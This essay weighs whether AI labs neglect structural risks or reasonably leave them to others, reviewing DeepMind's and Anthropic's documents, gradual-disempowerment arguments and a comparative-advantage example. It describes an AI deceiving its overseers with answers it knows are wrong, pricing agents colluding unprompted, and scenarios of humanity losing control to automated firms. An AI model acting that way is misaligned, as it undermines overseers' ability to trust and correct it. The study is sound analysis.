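# Do AI labs neglect structural risks, or sensibly leave them to others?

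## What structural risks are and what labs are said to overlook

Frontier labs, or labs for short, are the few companies that train the most capable general AI models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Most of their research on AI safety deals with two dangers: that someone could use a model to do harm, for instance to break into computer systems or make a biological weapon, and that a model could act against the intentions of the company that built it.

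Labs do much less about structural risks. These are harms that come from how many people, organizations or AI systems interact, and that changing one person's conduct or one system's design would not have prevented. For example, thousands of automated trading programs, each doing what its owner wants, could respond to one another's sales and crash a market, and fixing any single program would not have prevented the crash.

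Critics say labs neglect structural risks by leaving undone work that they should do, or at least make possible for others, and that nobody else does adequately. They suspect that commercial incentives are the cause, or that organizations dominated by engineers overlook these risks. Defenders argue that structural risks require laws, institutions and social science, so labs do better to leave them to governments and universities and work on the problems that only a developer can fix. This argument holds only if governments and universities do take on the work.

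### Accidents, misuse and structure

The idea of structural risk from AI goes back to *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short essay by two political scientists (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). They objected to sorting AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where a person uses it unethically. They argued that both labels focus attention on the last step before the harm, so remedies also target that step, such as ethics guidelines for engineers or punishment for culpable users. But a technology can do damage even when it works as designed and nobody misuses it. Their historical example was the European railway system before the First World War. Its interlocking schedules forced governments to mobilize fast and completely or not at all, and on one prominent but still disputed account, this helped cause the war and widen it.

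Someone thinking about misuse imagines reducing risk by changing a malicious person's motives or limiting their access, while someone thinking about accidents imagines a more careful engineer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assumed that in many situations the level of risk would stay about the same after either change. They compared such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

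AI can change the situation in which people make decisions, and that situation can in turn affect AI. Nuclear deterrence, for example, depends on each state's confidence that it could strike back after a first attack. If AI let a rival process enough data to track hidden missiles and submarines, that confidence would weaken, and even a state with purely defensive aims would feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. Any resulting war might involve no AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered this as an illustration and left open how plausible it was.

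Circumstances also shape how people build and use AI. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

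Zwetsloot and Dafoe's recommendations partly support each side of the dispute about labs. They wanted social scientists and historians to join the machine-learning researchers, and they held that no company or country could deal with many of these risks alone, which favors a division of labor. But they also observed weaknesses in the institutions a lab relies on when it leaves structural risks to others: social scientists had been slow to take an interest in AI, regulators tend to lack resources and competence, and no authority above states could impose rules on them.

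### Google DeepMind's four areas of risk

Six years later, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for keeping very capable AI safe, listed structural risk as one of four areas of risk. It grouped risks by what drives them, so that those with similar remedies would fall together.

| Area | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user intentionally instructs an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker gets an AI system's help in attacking critical infrastructure |
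| Misalignment | An AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | An AI system gives answers that convince its human overseers, although it knows they are wrong |
| Mistakes | An AI system produces a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm, without knowing that they would | An AI agent running a power grid overloads a line, unaware that the line needs maintenance |
| Structural risks | Harm arises from dynamics among several people, organizations or AI systems, and changing one person's behavior, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it | AI systems take over more and more political and economic responsibilities, and humanity gradually loses control |

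The plan concentrates on misuse and misalignment, and leaves out mistakes and structural risks. Its stated reasons are that mistakes are less likely to do severe harm and that structural risks are much harder for a developer to address. Dafoe, by then at Google DeepMind, co-wrote the plan, which cites the 2019 essay. So ignorance of the idea does not explain why this lab, at least, left structural risks out.

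A later chapter of the same plan describes structural risks differently, as harms that no human or AI intends and whose causes develop over a long enough time that people could in principle counteract them. A ten-minute market crash among trading programs fits the definition in the table but is too fast for the later one. The table's definition has the advantage of providing a test, which is whether the harm would still happen if one thing were changed.

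Shah and colleagues warn that their areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", and the Uber crash illustrates the overlap. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Jess Whittlestone and a co-author describe it as an accident, because the engineers showed some incompetence, but also as a risk with structural causes, because competition pushed them toward the decision. By the test in the table, the crash taken as a single event is not structural, because leaving one safety control on would have prevented the death. But other engineers in the same position would have felt the same pressure from rivals and managers, so changing one team would not remove the risk of such crashes across the industry.

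Whittlestone and the co-author therefore prefer to treat structure as a perspective one can take on any risk, not as a fixed list of risks. On their view, one can ask how much structural causes contribute to a particular risk and how much a change in incentives would reduce it, but it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. This makes it hard to measure how much labs do about structural risks, since research filed under misuse or accidents may also concern structural causes, and whoever does the counting has to decide which research to include.

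Calling a risk "structural" also affects who gets blamed for it. In the comments on David Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023; "x-risk" means existential risk), Rohin Shah, later the lead author of DeepMind's plan, remarked that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas "structural" suggests that no specific person or organization was in the wrong. Krueger, an AI safety researcher, thought this a good point but said that avoiding the word leads people to conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and to miss the incentives that push developers toward less caution. A lab that calls a risk structural may be describing it accurately while also shifting responsibility for it to others.

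### How people could lose influence gradually

A structural threat model is a step-by-step account of how a structural risk would lead to serious harm. One example is gradual disempowerment, which CBS News presented to a general audience in October 2026 in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that societies serve their members as well as they do because economies, states and cultures have needed people to take part in them, which has linked the success of institutions to human welfare. If AI can do what people do, but better or more cheaply, this link weakens, even if no AI seizes power or deceives anyone.

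In the economy, the process starts when AI outperforms people. A financial firm whose AI trades better than human traders earns more, and its competitors copy it. In its profile *Gradual disempowerment*, the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours imagines a later stage in which a corporate board tries to overrule its AI and the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure on decision-makers at all levels, because those who resist replacing people lose their place to those who do not. As AI replaces workers, they lose the leverage their labor gave them.

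In an interview recorded in August 2025, Rob Wiblin asked David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper and a former team lead at Anthropic, whether people might still own the machines and live on the profits. Duvenaud compared such owners to the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Owners who produce nothing and do not understand the economy they own would depend on others continuing to respect their property. Duvenaud admitted he had no decisive argument that people would fail to keep even a small share.

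Culture has depended on people to make it and to enjoy it. AI can now produce art and keep people company, and media companies can use it to make their content more addictive, which changes what audiences want and may in time affect how they vote. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots in practice, describes a link between such personal effects and the economy. A person may come away from a chatbot with a distorted picture of reality, or with value judgments that are not authentically their own. If teams of people and AI produce work that departs from human values for this reason, but outcompete people working without AI because they are more efficient, a growing share of economically and culturally important work will depart from human values too.

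A government funded by taxes on AI profits rather than on its citizens' labor has little incentive to give citizens a voice. Duvenaud argues that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because they needed them as workers and soldiers. A state whose economy runs on human work also has to let people move around and go about their business. If that work were no longer needed, millions of people would have both a grievance and the time to protest. Duvenaud expects governments to respond by restricting civil liberties, and expects those that do to gain an advantage over those that don't. AI would also give states new ways to influence what people think and do, which could make it harder for people to organize.

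Each of these changes makes the others harder to resist. Voters might try to protect human jobs by law, but companies that profit from replacing workers can use that money to shape policy and public opinion, and each success makes them wealthier. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think people could fail to stop the process even if they noticed it.

Making each AI faithful to its user would not break this loop, and could speed it up, because an AI that does just what a company wants will replace that company's workers efficiently. No user asks for the overall result, but each must either hand over one more task or fall behind a rival who does, even if its AI is perfectly obedient. If this account is right, single-system safety, the work of making one AI model behave as intended and resist misuse, does not address the cause of the problem. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) and some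 other critiques question the mechanism itself.

Two other structural threat models come up often. Developers in a race may each cut back on safety because a competitor that does so will release its model first. And AI agents that behave acceptably alone may do harm together, as when pricing programs at rival firms learn to keep prices high without being told to collude.

### Labs do little, labs should do more, nobody does enough

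Critics who say labs neglect structural risks tend to conflate three claims: that labs do little about these risks, that labs should do more, and that nobody does enough. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two, and each needs different evidence.

Whether labs do little about structural risks is a factual question, which their publications, plans and staffing can help answer. DeepMind's plan is some evidence that they do little, but it is one document from one lab and covers only technical research. Someone who accepts that labs do little may still think they have chosen well.

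Whether anyone is doing enough about a risk depends on the whole world's effort. In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, 80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and that many other risks have tens of people working on them. These estimates are rough, and they don't show how many people each problem needs. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that research on AI risk has focused on systems that become too powerful or too misaligned. They say it has paid far less attention to whether the organizations that build AI are drifting toward failure, as organizations did before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the 737 MAX crashes. Their criticism applies to the whole field, including researchers outside the labs.

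Duvenaud gave Wiblin a more mixed answer. Duvenaud said that standard research on loss of control to AI is "still massively underinvested in", and that work on how to align a civilization is even more so in relative terms. But Duvenaud added that progress on aligning a civilization is far harder, and that the problem is less neglected in one sense, because hardly anyone opposes better institutions. Duvenaud does think the field neglects the design of institutions that use language models as a tool and that take seriously the possibility of people losing control altogether.

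Even if the other two claims are true, it does not follow that labs should do more, because the missing work might belong in universities or ministries. 80,000 Hours wants more people to study gradual disempowerment, and suggests that they look for jobs in academia, think tanks and nonprofit research institutes. Critics of the labs have to show that labs have something other institutions lack, such as records of how people use their models or the power to decide how to release them. They also have to show that using it on structural risks would be worth giving up other safety work.

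## How to tell neglect from a division of labor

How much other safety work a lab should give up to work on structural risks depends partly on who else could work on those risks and what they would have to give up. Economists say that whoever gives up least by taking on a task has a comparative advantage in it, even if someone else would do it better. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary in the hospital should still leave the typing to a secretary, because typing would take time away from operations.

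### A lab and an institute

To apply this to labs, suppose that in one staff-year a lab can produce either 10 units of single-system safety work or 4 units of structural work, while an outside institute can produce either 2 units of single-system safety work or 3 of structural work. A unit is a fixed amount of useful research, and each organization has 10 staff-years available.

The lab is better at both kinds of work, but it gives up 2.5 units of single-system safety (10 ÷ 4) for each unit of structural work, while the institute gives up only about 0.67 (2 ÷ 3). If both split their staff evenly between the two, they produce 60 units of single-system safety and 35 of structural work. If the institute instead assigns everyone to structural work, it produces 30 units, and the lab can produce the other 5 with 1.25 staff-years. Structural output stays the same, and single-system output rises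 by almost half.

The lab could also stop structural work altogether, gaining 12.5 units of single-system safety and losing 5 units of structural work. That is a good trade if a unit of structural work is worth less than 2.5 units of single-system safety.

| Arrangement | Single-system safety | Structural work |
|---|---|---|
| Both split their staff evenly | 60 | 35 |
| Institute does only structural work, lab adds 1.25 staff-years | 87.5 | 35 |
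| Both specialize | 100 | 30 |
| Lab specializes, institute has no money | 100 | 0 |
| Both specialize, lab spends one staff-year preparing data for the institute | 90 | 60 |

Now suppose the institute has no money. Structural output falls to zero, although the lab's work hasn't changed. The first research on a problem is usually worth more than later research, so a unit of structural work may now be worth well over 2.5 units of single-system safety. The lab should then do some structural work itself or pay the institute to do it. If one lab salary would cover two institute researchers, they would produce 6 units of structural work, compared with 4 from one lab researcher.

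Or suppose the institute has its money, but the lab holds data that would raise the institute's output from 3 units per staff-year to 6. Without the data, the institute produces 30 fewer units of structural work. To make up the difference with its own researchers, the lab would need 7.5 staff-years and would lose 75 units of single-system safety. If preparing the data for release takes one staff-year, that staff-year adds 30 units of structural work, compared with 4 if it were spent on structural research. So even a lab that is right to leave structural work to others can be wrong to withhold its data. The gain depends on how many people can use the data. An institute with a single researcher would gain only 3 units.

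The example assumes that the hundredth researcher on a topic adds as much as the first. In practice, each additional researcher usually adds less, so even a specialized lab would probably do well to keep a few people on structural risks. The example also assumes that progress on single-system safety doesn't change the structural problem, which some critics of the labs deny.

### Dividing research without a planner

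Nobody assigns tasks to labs and institutes, so a sensible division would have to come about without a plan. Philosophers of science have studied how this can happen among scientists, starting with Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). The forum post *Research Motivations and "The Division of Cognitive Labor"* retells one of Kitcher's examples. One morning in 1787, the evidence slightly favors the old theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, by 0.51 to 0.49. At noon, an experiment by Lavoisier reverses the numbers. If every chemist works on the better-supported theory, they all work on phlogiston in the morning and all switch once the news has spread. With the evidence so close, chemistry would do better with people working on both theories.

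Ambition can produce that spread even if no researcher cares about the good of science. Suppose 90 researchers choose between an approach with a 60% chance of success and another with a 30% chance, and everyone on a successful approach is equally likely to win the prize for it. If all 90 choose the first, each has less than a 1% chance of winning, and the first to switch would have a 30% chance. People keep switching until 60 work on one and 30 on the other, when everyone's chance is 1%. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens similarly explained the custom of rewarding only the first person to make a discovery as a way to distribute effort among research programs.

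This work partly supports the labs' defenders by showing that people with self-interested motives can still divide research well. But ambition draws people to an uncrowded approach only if it offers a prize. The researchers in the example also know how many colleagues have chosen each approach and how likely each is to succeed. On the project page *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Michael Weisberg reports that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions of Kitcher's and Strevens's models and got qualitatively different behavior. They concluded that the models do not show that the reward for being first ensures the best division. A lab therefore cannot assume that someone else will do the work it leaves undone.

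### What the market pays for

An externality is harm that a decision causes to people other than those who made it, as when a factory pollutes a river that others drink from. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger called existential risk an externality and imagined making a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. In a world of eight billion people, that is 8,000 expected deaths. The developer collects the whole billion but bears only a one-in-a-million risk of dying. Safety has the reverse problem, because a developer who pays for it shares the benefit with everyone, including competitors who paid nothing.

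This argument applies to misaligned AI as much as to structural risks, so it cannot explain why labs work on one more than the other. A more specific argument starts from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), which treats the use of AI as delegation and sorts it by the number of people and AI systems involved. In single/single delegation, one person or organization hands a task to one AI system, and in multi/multi delegation, many people or organizations rely on many systems. Critch and Krueger observed that most technical research on catastrophic risks from AI had concentrated on the single/single case.

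Critch and Krueger expected single/single situations, in which one person directs one AI system, to be short-lived. Once a company has a powerful system, outsiders want a share in controlling it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The company can make money by selling copies, and rivals have reason to build their own. A method that lets one person direct one system safely will therefore soon be used by many people on many systems, where it may not be enough.

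Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, went on to ask which kinds of research companies would pay for anyway. They need robust systems, meaning ones that stay reliable when conditions change, because they cannot sell products that fail. Advertisers have always needed to learn people's preferences. Critch scored ten research areas from 0 to 10 for how neglected they were in 2015 and 2020 and would be in 2030. Six of them are:

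| Research area | What it studies | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | What people want, in a form an AI system can act on | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness | Keeping systems reliable when conditions change | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several AI systems that interact | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Interpretability | Making the reasoning of AI systems understandable to people | 8 | 6 | 2 |
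| Computational social choice | Using algorithms to make group decisions | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Holding people and institutions responsible for what AI systems do | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch called the scores entirely subjective, so they are one researcher's expectations and not evidence of what labs do, but they make the argument more precise. Critch expected multi-agent reinforcement learning, which deals with many AI systems, to keep growing in popularity because having AI systems interact is a useful way to train them. Critch thought its most likely use would be to help companies run fleets of machines. So a topic can involve many AI systems and still attract researchers if the results are useful to companies.

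The law strengthens the effect. Critch argued that a harm is easier to define and punish in law when one party is responsible for it. A company whose chatbot injures a customer can expect a lawsuit. If hundreds of companies' systems together cause a harm that none would have caused alone, there is no obvious defendant, and each company has little reason to spend money on preventing it.

### Whether safer systems make a safer society

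In the comments on Critch's post, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, argued for dividing the work. If researchers work out how to make one AI system serve one person, he argued, firms and governments can use such systems as they use other technology, and systems that represent different people can deal with one another in markets and democracies. He considered improving institutions one of the most important things anyone could work on, but he thought that work would mostly not look like AI research and doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it.

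Critch replied that giving everyone a more powerful and obedient assistant does not automatically make society healthier, and might hasten its decline. He said AI systems also need to fit into society, for example by being transparent and visibly fair to people other than their users. Otherwise they could cause political instability and intensify competition. Critch thought such problems were more likely to lead to existential catastrophe than systems at odds with their own users, and he called these problems structural risks, using Dafoe's term. Another commenter, Sammy Martin, thought it was too early to say that the remedies lie outside AI research. Experiments might show that AI agents tend to coordinate in some damaging way, which a specific regulation could then prevent.

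Critch also argued that progress in alignment speeds up the release of powerful AI and so leaves governments less time to agree on treaties. If so, the invented example is wrong to treat the two kinds of work as independent, because single-system safety work makes the structural problem more urgent. Christiano objected that this depends on how companies decide when to release a product. If they release it once it reaches a fixed level of reliability, research on reliability only brings the date forward. If they weigh reliability against speed, the same research also makes the released product more reliable. Critch answered that reliability matters so much in these decisions that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct. Critch (2024) later generalized the point in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, arguing that no area of technical research, including alignment, is sure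 to help humanity regardless of how people apply it.

The most detailed of these arguments is a story in Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that do not adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies trade more and more with one another, too fast for regulators to follow. Because they sell goods to people very cheaply, nobody can show in court that they do harm. By the time people realize that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, they depend too heavily on the companies to shut them down. Critch retells the story with engineers replaced before managers, and again with banks that adapt instead of being bypassed. Every version ends the same way because competition drives it.

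Critch compared economic competition to a group walking to a restaurant: if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Aligning one AI system, or shutting down one company, may likewise change little. This supports the complaint that making individual systems safe is not enough, but it also supports the labs' defenders, because no lab can reduce competition throughout an economy. Critch considered it valuable, and arguably necessary, both to give every AI system a strong preference against pushing people aside and to reduce competitive pressure. Only AI developers can do the first, while the second is mostly up to governments.

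### Five tests

Comparative advantage and commercial incentives would both lead labs to work mostly on single-system safety, so finding that they do doesn't show whether they are neglecting structural risks or sensibly leaving them to others. Five questions can help distinguish the two explanations.

1. Is it true that a lab's technical work could do little about the risk? In the example, the lab produces 4 units of structural work per staff-year. If it could produce more than 15, it would give up less than the institute for each unit, and the comparative advantage in structural work would pass to the lab. Of the 29 research directions in ARCHES, 17 concern several people, several AI systems or both, so Critch and Krueger at least expected technical researchers to find plenty to do. Only results can show whether they were right.

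2. Does lab attention follow ability or revenue? The two explanations come apart in unusual cases. Labs are well placed to study their own usage data for signs that people are handing over important decisions, but few customers would pay for the results. Customers would pay for research that helps their AI agents work together. If labs do the research that sells and skip the research that only they could do well, revenue explains their choices better. Since self-interested researchers can still arrive at a good division of labor, a lab that fails this test has not necessarily neglected anything.

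3. Has another institution accepted the work? A lab cannot leave a task to somebody who has not taken it on. Acceptance might be a legal duty, a budget or a research program. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) is a sign of government interest, but publishing a report does not commit a ministry to doing anything about the problem.

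4. Does that institution have the staff, data and authority to do the work? The institute without money would fail this test however willing it was. The requirements vary with the task. An economist studying how AI affects jobs needs data, while a regulator who wants to slow a race between developers needs legal power over all of them.

5. Do labs supply what only they hold, and refrain from obstructing others? Besides data, labs hold technical knowledge that governments need in order to make rules. Legislators rarely require what seems impossible. Critch observed that if the method needed to meet a demand is ten years of research away, companies can more easily maintain that nobody could meet it than if the method is one year away. A lab that publishes a working method removes that excuse for the whole industry, and a lab that lobbies against disclosure rules or suppresses its researchers'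 findings makes it harder for others to do the work.

A sound division of labor has to pass all of the last three tests. If an institution accepts the work but lacks the staff or the data, the work goes undone. The first test determines how much that matters for the labs, because the more their own research could achieve, the weaker their excuse for leaving the work to someone else.

### When each field counts on another

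Kulveit (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, compares a year and a half of conversations about gradual disempowerment to a shell game, the street trick in which the pea is always under a different shell. When Kulveit said that automation could deprive people of economic power, they often answered that the state would redistribute wealth. When Kulveit said that a state might respond less to citizens whose work and taxes it no longer needs, they answered that culture and democratic institutions would prevent that. When the concern was that culture might also drift away from human interests, they suggested that the economy or the government might provide a solution.

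Kulveit found the pattern especially common among specialists in one of these fields. Each answer is reasonable by itself, since states do regulate economies and culture does influence states. But a commenter on Kulveit's essay warned that if every specialist expects a solution from a field they know less about, they can all ignore a serious problem, much as bystanders at an accident each assume that someone else has called an ambulance.

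"That is a matter for governments" could reflect a sound division of labor or be a way to pass along work that nobody takes on. The third test, whether any government has accepted the work, distinguishes the two. Kulveit's argument also suggests a stricter version of the fourth test. If AI reduces the need for people in the economy, the state and culture at once, the same change that makes the work necessary may also be weakening the institutions that can do it today. For example, a tax authority could redistribute income now, but might not do so once the state no longer depended on its citizens.

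The essay is limited evidence about the labs because it consists of one person's recollections. Kulveit, who co-wrote the original paper on gradual disempowerment, calls it a subjective account that does not speak for the other co-authors. Kulveit guessed that fewer than ten economists were taking the problem seriously, but did not explain the estimate. In the conversations Kulveit recounts, people name other fields as responsible, but showing that those fields have failed to act would require evidence about the institutions themselves.

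One alignment researcher replied to Kulveit that gradual disempowerment was an important worry and that they could not refute it. But the researcher had many ideas for technical alignment and none for gradual disempowerment, and felt an impulse to dismiss the subject for that reason. The researcher concluded that it made sense to continue with technical alignment, which was going well, and that other people should consider working on gradual disempowerment. This is an argument from comparative advantage, and for one person it may well be correct. But if every alignment researcher reasons this way, the work will get done only if there are other people to do it.

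Kulveit also thinks that labs have reasons of their own to avoid the subject. Their founders worried about power and the technical risks of AI, and made plans when influence over the technology seemed to be enough. Kulveit's example is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The essay discusses progress in biology in detail, but offers little more than a call for a broader conversation about what should happen once the current economic system no longer makes sense. This would count against the labs on the second test, though an author writing outside their expertise might also be expected to be vague.

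Another commenter proposed the simpler explanation that most people hear a short summary of the argument, think it is wrong and do not look into the details. Kulveit answered that the essay was about people who do engage with the argument, and that being ignored is normal for any idea.

### Weaker threats and more urgent ones

Labs might have considered structural risks carefully and judged them less serious. *Why do we need social singularity?*, by Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences, offers some grounds for that judgment. It argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that drives the process forward but leave out the feedback that would hold it back. When technology threatens people's livelihoods, they tend to organize. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters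 have gone on strike over AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than the weavers.

Jedlička also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy, so either might slow or redirect the process. Resistance might even begin before AI can replace most people, because the expectation of such AI can itself provoke a political upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

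This is a good reason to be less confident that disempowerment would happen smoothly, but it doesn't justify ignoring structural risks. Jedlička accepts that some paths may still end in disempowerment and that suppressing a revolt could strengthen the existing order. The machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues considered revolt and expected security forces equipped with AI to contain it, although Jedlička thinks they gave it too little attention. The futures Jedlička finds more plausible include violent conflict within and between countries, which would be another structural risk.

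Labs may instead find structural threats too vague to work on. One commenter on Kulveit's essay suspected that this explains most of the lack of interest, since other threats seem "more obviously real and more shovel-ready". The commenter wanted detailed scenarios that would, for example, answer the objection that the state will step in by working out what the state might look like in five years. People who warned about misaligned AI once met the same disbelief and responded with more detailed arguments and examples of failures. Structural threats are therefore vague partly because people have done so little work on them. They might stay vague even after close study, but nobody can know that without trying.

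Another defense is that structural risks are serious, but single-system safety should come first because everything else depends on it. Christiano argued for alignment research on the grounds that highly competent AI systems might pursue aims nobody wants, and that this is less likely if developers can control what their systems are trying to do. Without that control, better laws and institutions might not help much. Critch and Krueger partly agreed, since they expected research on single/single delegation to help explain more complex cases. Kulveit often heard alignment researchers make a stronger claim, that aligned AI will solve the structural problems later and that without it humanity is doomed anyway.

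Kulveit replies that it matters whom the AI is aligned with. The most capable systems will probably belong to large companies or governments, and by the time they exist, weaker AI will already have changed what those organizations want and reduced their need for people. A system that faithfully serves its owner would have no particular reason to restore everyone else's influence. Critch adds that people who hand such questions to AI become less able to check whether the answers are reasonable.

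How long structural work can wait also depends on how quickly societies can respond. In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger gave precedents for both optimism and pessimism. In 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered that certain chemicals damage the ozone layer, governments signed the Montreal Protocol to ban them, without needing a theory of cooperation worked out in advance. The pessimistic precedents were the stock market "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, which competing firms' trading algorithms caused, and the First World War, in which commanders had not adapted their tactics to weapons such as the machine gun. Critch and Krueger did not predict which precedent AI would follow, but they recommended working through the problems of multi/multi delegation in technical detail before society becomes unstable enough to need the solutions.

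Putting single-system safety first can justify assigning nearly all of a lab's researchers to it. That priority is a much weaker reason to withhold data that outsiders could use, because sharing data takes far less of the lab's time than doing the research. Some of the data also has to be collected early, because once people depend on AI for most of their decisions, nobody will be able to record how they behaved before.

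## What labs' own documents say about the limits of their work

Labs have explained in writing some of their reasons for leaving structural risks to others. A research plan describes the problems a lab's researchers plan to work on. A safety framework lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, sets a threshold for each, and commits the lab to certain safeguards once a model crosses one.

Such documents are good evidence of the reasons a lab will defend in public, but poor evidence of its motives, because a lab that avoided a subject for commercial reasons could give the same explanation as one that had thought the matter through. They also reveal little about budgets, staffing or unpublished work. Readers of OpenAI's published framework, for example, could not have told whether the company still had its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. The *Financial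 Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team, but OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### Google DeepMind's case for leaving structural risks out

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan is the clearest statement of the division-of-labor view. About one of its more than one hundred pages covers structural risks. Shah and colleagues list eight such problems, including AI companions that draw people away from real relationships, surveillance that keeps dictators in power, and a population relying on one assistant for moral decisions. They note that some may not be severe enough for a plan about severe harm, and leave all eight to future work.

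One of their reasons is that structural risks differ so much that each tends to need its own remedy. Misuse is easier to plan for, because a lab can hinder both hackers and terrorists, despite their different aims, by keeping dangerous abilities out of their reach. The variety of structural risks is a good reason not to write a single chapter of remedies for them, but a weaker reason to leave them all alone, since a group that large and varied probably includes some that a lab can do something about. For instance, a lab decides how its chatbot responds to a user who has stopped seeing friends, and whether its assistant gives millions of people the same answer to a moral question or helps them think it through.

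Shah and colleagues also argue that structural risks often require new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot create. This is hard to dispute for gradual disempowerment, because no lab decides how a state raises its taxes. But a risk can depend on outside institutions and still leave a lab with plenty to do, as their discussion of misuse shows. If one developer blocks dangerous requests and another does not, an attacker can switch to the less secure system, so all developers have to act. They call governance at least as important as technical work, but still give misuse a long chapter because the lab has its own part to do. That part even includes work well outside the lab, such as using AI to patch weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers find them.

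A third reason is political. Deciding what counts as a solution to a structural problem may require public debate, and Shah and colleagues doubt that most of these problems will have a single technical answer. This is probably their best argument. People disagree about whether friendship with a chatbot is a loss, and a company has no mandate to decide for them. But the argument is about choosing a remedy, and a lab could measure how many of its users have replaced friends with chatbots without deciding whether they should.

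The plan also describes structural risks as slow enough that people could in principle counteract them. For risks short of severe harm, Shah and colleagues recommend releasing a technology in stages, watching for problems through monitoring and incident reports, and then responding to them. This approach seems to suit slow structural risks, but it works only if somebody is watching. The plan assigns nobody to do this, even though some early signs would appear in the lab's own products.

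### Training models to follow loosely worded rules

Shah and colleagues expect much of their technical work to help with structural risks as well. For example, they say that methods for aligning a model to any chosen target would let governments "regulate models to fuzzy specifications".

Laws often use words such as "fair" and "reasonable" that nobody can turn into exact instructions for a computer. Suppose a legislature wants AI systems that screen tenants to treat applicants fairly. If developers can train a model on examples and judgments of fair treatment, the legislature can write the law much as it would for a human letting agent. Otherwise, developers would have to program precise rules, and the legislature would have to define fairness in every possible case, or companies could say that compliance was impossible.

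But a rule of this kind applies to one model at a time, and gradual disempowerment could happen without any model breaking a rule. Similarly, a fishing boat can follow every rule about nets and still add to overfishing, so governments set a total catch and give each boat a quota. Better alignment could make an AI system keep to its quota, but somebody else would have to set the total and enforce it. Alignment research therefore gives institutions a useful tool, if those institutions exist and want to use it.

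### Anthropic's argument for studying society from inside a lab

A year later, Anthropic (2026) argued nearly the opposite in *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute*, the May 7 agenda of its group for studying how AI affects the world. Anthropic had long held that safety research requires close contact with the most capable AI systems, and the agenda extends this reasoning to research on security, the economy and society. Anthropic says that from inside the company it can already see software engineering jobs changing radically, new threats emerging from its own systems, and early signs of AI speeding up AI research.

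Several of the agenda's questions closely match problems that Google DeepMind's plan leaves out.

| Problem outside the scope of Google DeepMind's plan | Question on the Anthropic Institute's agenda |
|---|---|
| Everyone relies on the same AI assistant for moral decisions | What happens to a population's beliefs when many people consult the same few models? |
| AI does people's work and undermines their sense of achievement | What would help people find meaning elsewhere if paid work mattered much less? |
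| AI makes unprecedented surveillance possible | Does AI make surveillance cheaper, more effective or both? |
| AI upsets the balance between attack and defense | Will AI give attackers a lasting advantage in fields such as hacking and biology? |

The two labs disagree about whether an AI developer is well placed to work on such problems. Google DeepMind thinks it is not, because the remedies lie outside the company, while Anthropic considers itself well placed because it has some of the evidence. Both can be right if studying a problem and solving it are separate tasks, and Anthropic does say that its findings should help governments and the public make decisions. Google DeepMind's plan does not separate the two tasks, so it sets aside studying these problems as well as solving them.

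At one point in its agenda, Anthropic considers intervention as well as study. It asks whether AI companies and governments could together speed up or slow down the spread of AI in individual sectors, much as central banks influence inflation by changing interest rates. If they could, labs would have a direct means of reducing some structural risks, contrary to what Shah and colleagues assumed. Anthropic poses this only as a question, and also asks whether using such a control would clearly benefit the public.

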